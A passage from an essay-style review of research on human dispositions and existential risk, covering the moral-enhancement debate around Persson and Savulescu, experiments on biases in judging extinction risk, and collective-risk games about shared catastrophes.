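Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, object that such theories depend on the theorist's values. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people inherited a sense of just reward from small hunting bands, and that it now threatens free markets. Persson and Savulescu also start from life in small groups, but they want to strengthen people's sense of justice. They identify the opposite defect because they want to protect the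 poor and future generations, while Hayek wanted to protect markets. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio don't consider this a reason to reject mismatch theories, but it means that we can't determine from evolutionary history which dispositions are defects.

Critics also find the evolutionary story largely redundant. Persson and Savulescu identify human limitations by looking at terrorism and climate change, which they could do without knowing anything about prehistory. The story mainly adds the suggestion that these limitations are hard to change. That doesn't follow from their having evolved, because evolved responses can be flexible, and cultural habits can also be very hard to change.

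Persson and Savulescu have some evidence that evolved dispositions are hard to change. Parents still favour their own children, although social reformers since Plato have wanted them not to, and many people fear spiders in countries where no spider is dangerous. But people can change their behaviour without changing the disposition. Someone who strongly prefers to spend money now can still build up a pension if an employer deducts the contributions from their pay first.

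This account of prehistory is disputed. According to Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio, archaeologists have not found evidence of widespread fighting between groups in the Upper Pleistocene, the period in which these dispositions supposedly formed. Some living hunter-gatherers belong to networks about ten times larger than the 150 or so people usually assumed. Persson and Savulescu cite the Yanomamö of the Amazon, among whom two in five men have reportedly taken part in a killing, but the Yanomamö grow crops, so they are a doubtful model for people who lived before farming. Experiments have also found no correlation between how much people cooperate with their own group and how hostile they are to outsiders.

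The claim that people today neglect distant dangers may still be true, but it has to rest on evidence about people today.

### Moral progress and institutions

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that conflict between groups shaped human morality, but they deny that it left people with a fixed hostility to outsiders. They compare this hostility to the armour of certain water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect a predator's chemicals in the water while they develop. Armour takes resources to grow and slows the flea down, so it's better to grow it only when needed. Hostility also has drawbacks, because a hostile group loses trade, marriages and allies. Buchanan and Powell therefore expect people to become more hostile when they detect signs of attack, scarcity or disease, and more open to outsiders when they don't.

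On this account, concern for outsiders is a "luxury good". It spreads widely only where people have escaped harsh conditions, and it can erode if those conditions return or if enough people wrongly believe they have returned. Leaders may benefit from encouraging that belief.

The theory gives hope for peaceful times but is much less reassuring about emergencies. A severe pandemic or a threatened war would provide the cues that make people exclude outsiders, just when states most need to cooperate. However, Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio cite cross-cultural research that casts doubt on competition and disease as triggers, so both this worry and the hope that prosperity would remove the problem may be overstated.

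Persson and Savulescu reply that the water-flea model covers only part of human morality. People neglect their own old age and future generations, though neither threatens them. Nepotism flourishes even in rich royal courts. People also often fall short of official morality. European Union law requires full regard for animal welfare, yet farmers there raise and kill billions of animals. Few rich countries have met the old United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

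Past moral progress may also not extend to existential risk, because future people can't testify, organise or revolt. Enslaved people did all three, and their resistance helped to end slavery. Animals can't do these things either, yet their legal protections have grown, so the obstacle may be surmountable. But the gap between law and practice is especially wide for animals.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history even though human nature has stayed much the same. He credits states that punish aggression, trade that makes other people more valuable alive than dead, and the spread of literacy and reasoning. If he's right, a species with poor dispositions can still behave well under good institutions. Persson and Savulescu themselves quote his estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two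 billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society.

They answer that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could end life on Earth. This is a good answer about extinction, because average violence can fall while existential risk rises. Suppose that wars in one century kill a fifth of the population but could never kill everyone. In a later century, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies in war and a 5% chance that everybody does. The expected share of people killed has fallen from 20% to 5%, yet the risk of extinction has risen from zero to 5%. Pinker's history supports the claim that institutions can restrain people, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably enough when a single failure would be irreversible.

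Persson and Savulescu also doubt that voters will support the institutions. Buchanan and Powell note that laws can make people act as if foreigners mattered as much as compatriots, even if they don't feel that way. Persson and Savulescu agree, but point out that in a democracy voters have to elect the politicians who propose such laws.

### Kemp's rival diagnosis

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, told Carrington (2025), in *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*, that the threats are "not about human nature". He blames them on a few secretive, rich and powerful groups, such as the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

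*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) uses "Goliath" for a society in which one person or group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks three conditions allow Goliaths to grow: resources that people can see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a small group can monopolise; and land that people can't easily leave. The resulting competition for power favours people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and rival rulers then drive one another into arms races. On this account, the average person's dispositions are good enough, and the problem is who gets to decide.

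Kemp also disputes the view that prehistory was violent. Pinker estimated that about 15% of Palaeolithic people died by violence. Kemp cites a 2013 survey by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, who examined records of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites and found a single case of mass conflict, at the Jebel Sahaba cemetery in Sudan. Pinker's figure includes individual murders, and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. But the survey is evidence against constant warfare between groups.

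Kemp has also compiled a dataset of 300 states over five thousand years. He finds that a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries and stays high afterwards, and that signs of rising inequality nearly always came before a collapse. To show that inequality causes collapse, he would also have to show that it rose less in comparable states that survived. The end of a state is also far from an existential catastrophe, and Kemp argues that ordinary people often became healthier or freer afterwards.

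His account fits nuclear weapons well, since few people decide to build or launch one and most of humanity has no say. It fits climate change less well, since billions of people burn fuel and many of them vote against making fuel more expensive, though companies have influenced what these people believe.

Kemp would give important decisions to randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts first. He imagines such a jury deciding whether to hold the Trinity test in 1945 and is almost certain that it would have refused. It's hard to be that sure, because Japan had not surrendered, and jurors might have thought a tiny chance of igniting the atmosphere worth taking to end the war. They would also have faced the same incomplete physics as the scientists. Still, such juries could be used to test the two diagnoses against each other. If well-informed juries repeatedly accepted present sacrifices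 to protect future people, the problem would lie more in who holds power than in ordinary human dispositions. Repeated refusals would make Persson and Savulescu's explanation the better one.

### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic modification to change people's moral dispositions. They want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and suggest, for instance, that biomedical methods might make men more like women in empathy and aggression. The philosopher Thomas Douglas defends a narrower version in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), in which people could permissibly weaken emotions that interfere with good motives.

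The evidence that any of this would work is very thin, as Persson and Savulescu largely concede. In 2013 they admitted that the techniques were not imminent and might well come too late. In 2017 they wrote that biomedical means of changing many of the dispositions on their list did not yet exist and might never exist. They don't believe current drugs such as oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, would make people care more equally about those near and far. Their clearest working example is hormonal castration, which reduces the sex drive of paedophiles. This shows that a drug can weaken a particular urge, but protecting humanity would require lasting changes in how people treat strangers and future generations.

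Interest has since extended to psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments for and against using them for moral enhancement. The review would not test whether the drugs improve people's decisions.

Genetic changes would also be slow. Children born from altered embryos today couldn't vote for about 18 years. Even if every child born from now on were altered, it would take roughly half a century for them to become a majority of voters.

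Harris objects that enhancement would take away freedom, which he locates in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, he holds that the only reliable ways to make people morally better, now or in the foreseeable future, are socialization, education, parental supervision and general improvements in thinking. Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined, a treatment that makes us choose well more often leaves us free. If freedom requires that our choices are not determined, no treatment can fully control them. Nobody thinks a thoroughly honest person is less free because she finds it almost impossible to cheat a friend.

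This works fairly well for someone who chooses the treatment, but it does much less to justify compulsion. The part of their argument about malicious individuals seems to require compulsion, because people who want to commit mass murder are unlikely to volunteer. Even a programme that reached 99.9% of eight billion people would miss eight million. Voluntary enhancement could more plausibly help with the other half of the problem, the voters who won't pay for prevention. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) adds that enhancement could make some malicious people more dangerous while making others less so. For example, someone who already believes that humanity should die out for the sake of animals might act on that belief more readily if a drug increased his compassion for animals.

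Harris also thinks moral enhancement is redundant, since better thinking could achieve the same result. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and still don't do it, so they need stronger motivation as well as better understanding. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* gives the example of racism, where learning that racist beliefs are false doesn't remove every xenophobic reaction. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated, because improving someone's thinking involves developing some moral qualities.

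The philosopher Robert Sparrow worries that if scientists could make some people morally better than others, the enhanced might claim a greater right to rule, when democracy depends on citizens regarding one another as equals. Persson and Savulescu can answer that people already differ in moral character, and that they aim to bring most people closer to those who now care most about others, which would narrow the differences. But the treatment would widen the differences if only a willing or wealthy minority took it. Their 2017 paper also describes equal human worth as philosophically hard to justify, which would do little to reassure Sparrow.

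The philosopher Nicholas Agar warns that partial enhancement could be dangerous, because moral judgement depends on several capacities working together and strengthening only one may make decisions worse. A judge with greatly increased sympathy, for example, might release every tearful defendant and overlook future victims because she never sees them. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that altruism is closely tied to partiality and that increasing it can lead to bad decisions. They reply that education would have to guide it, and that they aim only to raise it to levels already found in the most altruistic people.

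But their concessions about the science strengthen Agar's objection. They expect that future treatments may make altruism stronger, but they foresee none that would make it less partial. The first enhancement would therefore probably increase altruism while leaving it just as partial. Greater concern for one's own children or country, without more concern for anyone else, could make an arms race worse.

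### Who would choose the enhancement?

Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, argues that the moral defects that make enhancement attractive would also prevent it from succeeding. Unenhanced people would have to fund the research, decide which dispositions count as better, approve the treatment and persuade others to take it. Persson and Savulescu say that voters reject sacrifices for the global poor and future generations. The same voters would seem unlikely to pay for a treatment that would make them want to accept those sacrifices.

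One possible answer is that making one good decision can be easier than making good decisions for a lifetime. A smoker who can't refuse the next cigarette may still book an appointment at a clinic. Similarly, people who repeatedly give in to short-term interests might agree once to a treatment that would help them stop. They would not need to discover new moral truths first, because Persson and Savulescu define enhancement as strengthening people's motivation to do what they already think is right.

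The smoker, however, knows that he wants to stop and can see whether the treatment has worked. People disagree about how much they owe to foreigners, animals and future generations, and a person whose values a drug had changed might approve of the change because of the drug. If Kemp is right that competition for power selects ruthless people, those people would also run the programme. They would decide what a better human being is, and they could exempt themselves. The same difficulty arises if people hand their protection to an AI system, because unenhanced humans would have to make that choice too.

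## Experiments on individual judgement of extinction risk

Psychologists can test whether people misjudge rare and enormous dangers without first settling how human dispositions evolved. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) reviewed the findings of such tests in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, published in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The essay describes about ten biases, or systematic errors of judgement, and suggests how each could distort decisions about existential risk. The experiments concerned subjects such as birds, floods and English words, because nobody had yet studied how people think about existential risk itself. Researchers have since done so, and some of their results contradict his predictions.

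### Yudkowsky's catalogue of biases

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the reverse because words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park".

Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers an extinction. His best support is that people living on flood plains turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can strengthen this false sense of security. They stop small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly damage rises.

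The letter experiment was repeated successfully in 2016 with about 2,900 participants, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications. The explanation for the result is less certain. *Availability* attributes the error to how easily examples come to mind, but *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results, could account for all 200 significant findings in the later literature on ease of recall.

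Another standard example of misjudged risk has held up less well. In a 1978 study, Americans judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that their errors matched biases in which deaths newspapers reported. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared the original data with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated such deaths only in the American data. Pachur suggests that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on media coverage.

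Availability also doesn't clearly predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. Human extinction may seem unlikely because nobody has witnessed it, or likely because many people have seen it in films. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), who extend Yudkowsky's list to judgements about AI, think someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may see AI as more dangerous. If the same bias can explain both too little worry and too much, researchers have to ask people what they believe to find out which way they err.

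The evidence for scope neglect is mixed too. In the best-known experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, people would pay only four times as much when the risk of death from drinking water was 600 times greater. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird and base their offer on how it makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect. But each group in the bird study saw only one number, and people may have ignored it because they had nothing to compare it with.

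Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) reported a related effect in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*: people thought it more beneficial to save a fixed number of lives when fewer were at risk, for example 4,500 out of 11,000 instead of 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate two of the studies in 2021, in *Numbing or sensitization?*. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists three failures to replicate the first study, with an effect in the opposite direction, and classes the overall outcome as mixed. This casts doubt on the claim about proportions but not on the bird and water results, which concern the total number saved.

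Overconfidence has the strongest support. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. A later group did better after feedback and a long explanation of the problem, but 19% of the answers still fell outside their ranges. Experts are overconfident too. Seven leading engineers estimated how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it.

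The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has since tested people closer to real decisions. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). They were especially prone to false positives, placing too much confidence in statements that were false. Overconfidence can therefore produce false alarms as well as complacency, and a false alarm about an enemy's plans may be just as dangerous. Two minutes of training improved the officials' judgements significantly, though the improvement may not last in a crisis.

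Yudkowsky also discusses the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a part of it. In one group of students who read about a politically active woman called Linda, 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Cheng, Fong and colleagues replicated the effect with 1,032 participants. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. Extinction could likewise come from any of several causes.

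A list like this is easy to misuse, because anyone who knows enough biases can find one in any unwelcome argument. Yudkowsky warns about this himself, and says that someone who suspects a bias should first show that the other person has the facts wrong. Psychologists have named over 200 biases, and Davies and Roy-Stang complain that many overlap and that nobody has worked out how they are connected.

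### Dividing money among several dangers

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people divide a budget among dangers when humanity has to survive all of them. Let $s_i$ be the chance of surviving danger $i$ if nobody spends anything on it. Let $a_i$, its addressability, be the amount by which each unit of money raises that chance, and $v_i$ the amount spent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

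$$S = \prod_i (s_i + a_i v_i)$$

Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe multiply, a measure helps more if it raises one of them by a larger proportion, even if it adds fewer percentage points. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% is better than raising the second from 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

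The best use of the next unit of money depends on the ratio $s_i/a_i$. A low ratio means that the danger is hard to survive, cheap to reduce, or both. The money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that danger's survival chance and therefore its ratio, and once it has caught up with the next danger's ratio, the two should share what is left. If two dangers both deserve some of a total budget $T$, the first should get

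$$v_1 = \frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_2}{a_2} - \frac{s_1}{a_1}\right)$$

Suppose two dangers have survival chances of 0.5 and 0.6 and addressabilities of 0.4 and 0.35, and the budget is 1. The ratios of survival chance to addressability are 1.25 and about 1.71, so the first danger should get about 0.73 and the second about 0.27.

| Spent on first danger | Spent on second danger | Chance of surviving both |
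|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 54% |
| 0 | 1 | 47.5% |

An equal split is a mistake here, but it lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. The loss can be much larger in other cases. If the budget could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 5% to 55%, or another from 90% to 99%, it should all go to the first, which gives a 49.5% chance of surviving both. An equal split would give about 28%.

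In the first experiment, 783 Americans who had passed an attention check each imagined directing an organisation with $100 million to divide among three dangers. Each solved six problems from a set of 120. Their answers differed from the optimum in two ways.

Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if all the money goes to one danger and about 1.10 if it is split equally among the three. The optimal allocations averaged 0.83, while the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. Elga and colleagues describe this as a bias in mean allocations, so some of the evenness may come from averaging over people who favoured different dangers.

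Participants also gave too little extra money to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the answers, with one weight for the survival chance and another for addressability. Weights of 3.63 and 2.98 would match the optimal allocations. The participants' weights were 0.97 and 2.39, which is far too low for survival chance but fairly close for addressability. Participants had not added the chances instead of multiplying them, because someone who did that would have put everything on the most addressable danger.

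In a second experiment, two new framings did not improve people's allocations. One group of 797 people read how much the money would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the chance of the disaster. Another 492 people also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, so they did not have to do the division. Allocations in both groups closely resembled those in the first experiment, and their correlation with the optimal allocations fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

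With 2,072 participants in total, these departures are unlikely to be due to chance. It's harder to say how much they matter, because the main text reports how far people's allocations were from the optimum but not how much this reduced survival. As the table shows, a noticeably wrong allocation can reduce survival only slightly.

The second departure probably matters less for real dangers than for those in the experiment, where survival chances ranged from 1% to 99%. If humanity has a 94% chance of surviving one danger this century and a 99% chance of surviving another, the two ratios differ almost entirely because of addressability, which people handled fairly well. Spreading money may also be more sensible than it looks. Elga and colleagues assumed that every dollar spent on a danger does as much good as the one before, which they accept is usually unrealistic. If the first million dollars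 achieves more than the tenth, spreading the money is often right.

They suggest that advisers should show decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, so that nobody has to multiply anything in their head. They didn't test this, but the error looks like one that an institution with a competent analyst could avoid.

### How bad people think extinction would be

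Elga and colleagues told people what to aim for, whereas Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people what they valued. Their paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst, but they may disagree about whether the first and second outcomes differ more than the second and third. Someone who sees a larger difference between the second and third finds extinction uniquely bad, presumably because survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

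In the British control group, 213 of 257 people ranked the outcomes as expected, and only 23% of those 213 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues changed the question for other groups. One group read about zebras instead of people, and another read about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. A third read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and none if everybody died. A fourth read that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

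| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. The increase with zebras supports the first claim, because their deaths probably upset people less. The sterility result is weaker evidence for it, because the American increase was not statistically significant. The result with the reminder supports the second claim, but the reminder asked people to "please remember" the long-term consequences, and some may have taken this as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The figures in the last column come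 from only 28 people in the control version and 37 in the other.

These findings are consistent with the public caring about extinction. In a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of respondents called extinction bad, and on average they leaned towards thinking that funding its prevention mattered more than funding other areas of government, such as health and education.

### How likely and how important people think it is

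*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in its American surveys and 15% in a Chinese one, though the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The American figure is close to the 6% median that the paper cites from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. These results conflict with Yudkowsky's argument about availability, which implies that people should think extinction very unlikely.

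They then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In the first American survey 71% of respondents, and in the Chinese survey 64%, set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they did not think extinction was likely enough to be the highest priority.

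But the answers depended heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked the same Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, 63% agreed. So at least a third of the sample agreed that it should come first but also set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk. The median respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on the problem, which would be more than ten trillion dollars a year. In another American survey, people who had to rank eight issues put extinction sixth on average, below law and order and above only transport and car crashes.

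Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by saying how likely an event that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This was meant to make them notice how much more was at stake in extinction. It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but made no significant difference to how participants would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing issues such as healthcare and homelessness.

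The second experiment, with 568 people, gave half of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability. Most learned the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems. The training didn't change their priorities or thresholds, but it lowered their estimates of the risk, to a median of 5% compared with 12% without training. It therefore increased the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

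Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. This gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention, though it may be explained by the groups answering slightly different questions in a different order. Perhaps most people have no settled view about how extinction compares with homelessness, and form one when a researcher asks.

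### Public support for using nuclear weapons

The scenarios so far barely involve enemies, and people may judge mass death differently in a war. In the 2017 paper *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a stalled ground war against Iran. The president could continue the invasion, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president dropped the bomb.

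Increasing the number of deaths twentyfold lowered the preference for the bomb by only eight percentage points and left approval almost unchanged. This looks like scope neglect, but some respondents may have understood the numbers and believed that a president should put his own soldiers first, however many enemy civilians died.

Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons during a war. Their scenario does not involve existential risk, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Americans might be far less willing to strike a country that could destroy their cities in return. Still, these results suggest that public revulsion is a fairly weak safeguard against the first use of a nuclear weapon.

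### Mistakes and moral disagreements

Only some of these results are evidence that people reason badly about extinction. Overconfidence is an error whatever a person values, since nobody wants statements that they call 90% certain to be true only 60% of the time. The allocations in Elga and colleagues' experiments were also errors, because the researchers had set the goal and people fell short of it. People also make an error when they say how high the risk of extinction would have to be to make it the highest priority, judge that the risk is lower than that, and then agree that it should be the highest priority.

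The British people who didn't find extinction uniquely bad may not have been mistaken. At today's population, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity would kill about 6.5 billion people, and killing the rest would add about 1.6 billion deaths. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad because of the deaths, and that people who are never born lose nothing, should say that the first 6.5 billion deaths make a bigger difference than the last 1.6 billion. Many philosophers reject this view of why extinction is bad, but others defend it.

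The reminder helps to separate the two explanations. The British group that read it was about 27 percentage points more likely than the control group to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had overlooked the future but care about it once they think of it. Half of those who read the reminder still disagreed, and for them a difference in values is a more plausible explanation. The further rise in the utopia version isn't evidence of error, because that version changed the facts, and it is reasonable to mind losing a wonderful future more than an ordinary one.

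People's low ranking of extinction is harder to classify. Coleman and colleagues note that respondents may put relieving present suffering first, or may believe that extinction can be prevented in theory but doubt that anyone knows how. Over 90% of the Americans they asked thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but people can believe this and still think the money would be better spent on a hospital.

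For many decisions the moral disagreement matters less than it seems. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 400 million expected deaths at today's population, more than three times the number road accidents would cause in a century at their present rate. Someone who gave no weight to unborn generations would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, if prevention worked. The disagreement matters most when a government has to choose between saving many lives in a disaster that humanity would survive and slightly lowering the risk of extinction.

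### From the public to officials

Nearly all the participants in the experiments on extinction were members of the public, recruited online. They are the right people to ask if we want to know whether voters would support prevention. But Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters would make the necessary sacrifices, and these surveys can't settle whether they would, because respondents can say that the world should spend 11% of its income without giving up any of their own.

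These experiments are a much less certain guide to how officials decide. Elga and colleagues say the experiments should be repeated with policymakers before anyone draws strong conclusions about what societies should do. A minister dividing a budget has weeks to decide, staff who can do the arithmetic, and colleagues who may object. But the minister also has an election to win and departments that defend their share, which could make the decision worse than a volunteer's.

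Friedman's national security officials are the only group here that can be compared with the general public, and they had the same tendency to be overconfident. Dartmouth reports that this tendency was consistent among civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. Experience in national security evidently doesn't prevent it. But the officials were judging present facts and near-term events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. Nobody has shown that officials also divide money badly among existential risks, or that they forget the long-term future when they think about extinction.

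The people who run an institution may also differ from the public in what they value. Of the 28 people working to reduce existential risk who answered the control version of Schubert and colleagues' question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. An agency for preventing extinction would probably attract similar people, who might protect the long-term future better than an average citizen would. They would also be spending public money on a judgement that fewer than a quarter of people in the British and American samples shared without prompting.

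## Experiments with groups facing a shared catastrophe

People who judge a danger correctly may still leave others to pay for preventing it. Researchers study this problem with the collective-risk game, in which group members must together contribute a set amount or risk losing most of their money. The stakes are small, but the players give up money they could have taken home, unlike people answering a survey.

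### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game with groups of six. Each player starts with €40. In each of ten rounds, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep their remaining money, and the researchers spend the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it holds less, the players lose their remaining money with a probability they know from the start.

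The target is €120, half the group's total money, so a player who gives a fair share of €2 a round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything and the risk of loss is $p$, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ euros on average. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

| Risk of loss | A fair contributor keeps, if the group succeeds | Each player keeps on average, if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
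|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk of losing their money, players did better on average by keeping it than by giving up half to prevent the loss, so the groups that failed weren't making a mistake. At 50%, the two options were worth the same on average. Players clearly stood to gain from success only at 90%, and half the groups still failed at that level of risk, most of them narrowly.

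Selfishness alone doesn't explain those failures. Suppose a group is €4 short in the last round and one player has €20 left. She keeps €16 if she gives the €4, but only €2 on average if nobody fills the gap. Even a completely selfish player should therefore pay if she thinks nobody else will, but each player may hope that somebody else will do it. A group can then fall just short of its target, and its players lose, on average, most of the money they have left.

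The results at low risk are a poor guide to how people would treat a low risk of extinction. In purely financial terms, prevention is worthwhile if the share of wealth it costs is smaller than the probability of losing everything. In the game, prevention costs 50% of wealth, far more than anyone proposes to spend on preventing extinction. People would also lose much more than money in an extinction.

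The success rate at 90% risk also varies between experiments. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues repeated that version without mentioning climate change, and more than 65% of their 12 groups reached the target. With so few groups, the difference from Milinski's result may be due to chance. They also ran versions in which players knew only that the game would last ten rounds on average, and players gave more in the early rounds. This was enough to keep the success rate about the same when the game could end as early as round eight, but fewer groups succeeded when it could end as early as round six.

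### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

Players in Milinski's game know that €120 is enough, but nobody knows how much is enough to prevent most existential risks. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when the threshold is uncertain, with 500 students in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg.

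Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten members. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was exactly 150 chips in one of the five versions of the game. In the other four, a computer picked it at random from a known range, with an average of 150, after the students had made their decisions.

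Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and nine members have bought 15 chips each. If the tenth does the same, the group is safe and she finishes with €32.50, including €20 that nobody could spend on chips. If she skips her five expensive chips, she saves €5, but the group misses the threshold and she finishes with €22.25. So she has no reason to skip them as long as the others buy their share.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the other nine players have each bought all 20 of their chips, the tenth can rule out catastrophe by also buying 20, which leaves her with €30. If she skips her ten expensive chips, the chance of catastrophe rises only to 10%, and she can expect to finish with €38. Each of the others has the same incentive. If all ten skip their expensive chips, the total falls to 100, catastrophe is practically certain and everyone finishes with €20.

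More generally, if the range is $w$ chips wide, each extra chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by $1/w$, which is worth $15/w$ euros to the person who buys it. An expensive chip costs her €1 and returns 5 cents, so buying it is in her own interest only if

$$\frac{15}{w} \geq 0.95, \quad\text{or}\quad w \leq 15.8$$

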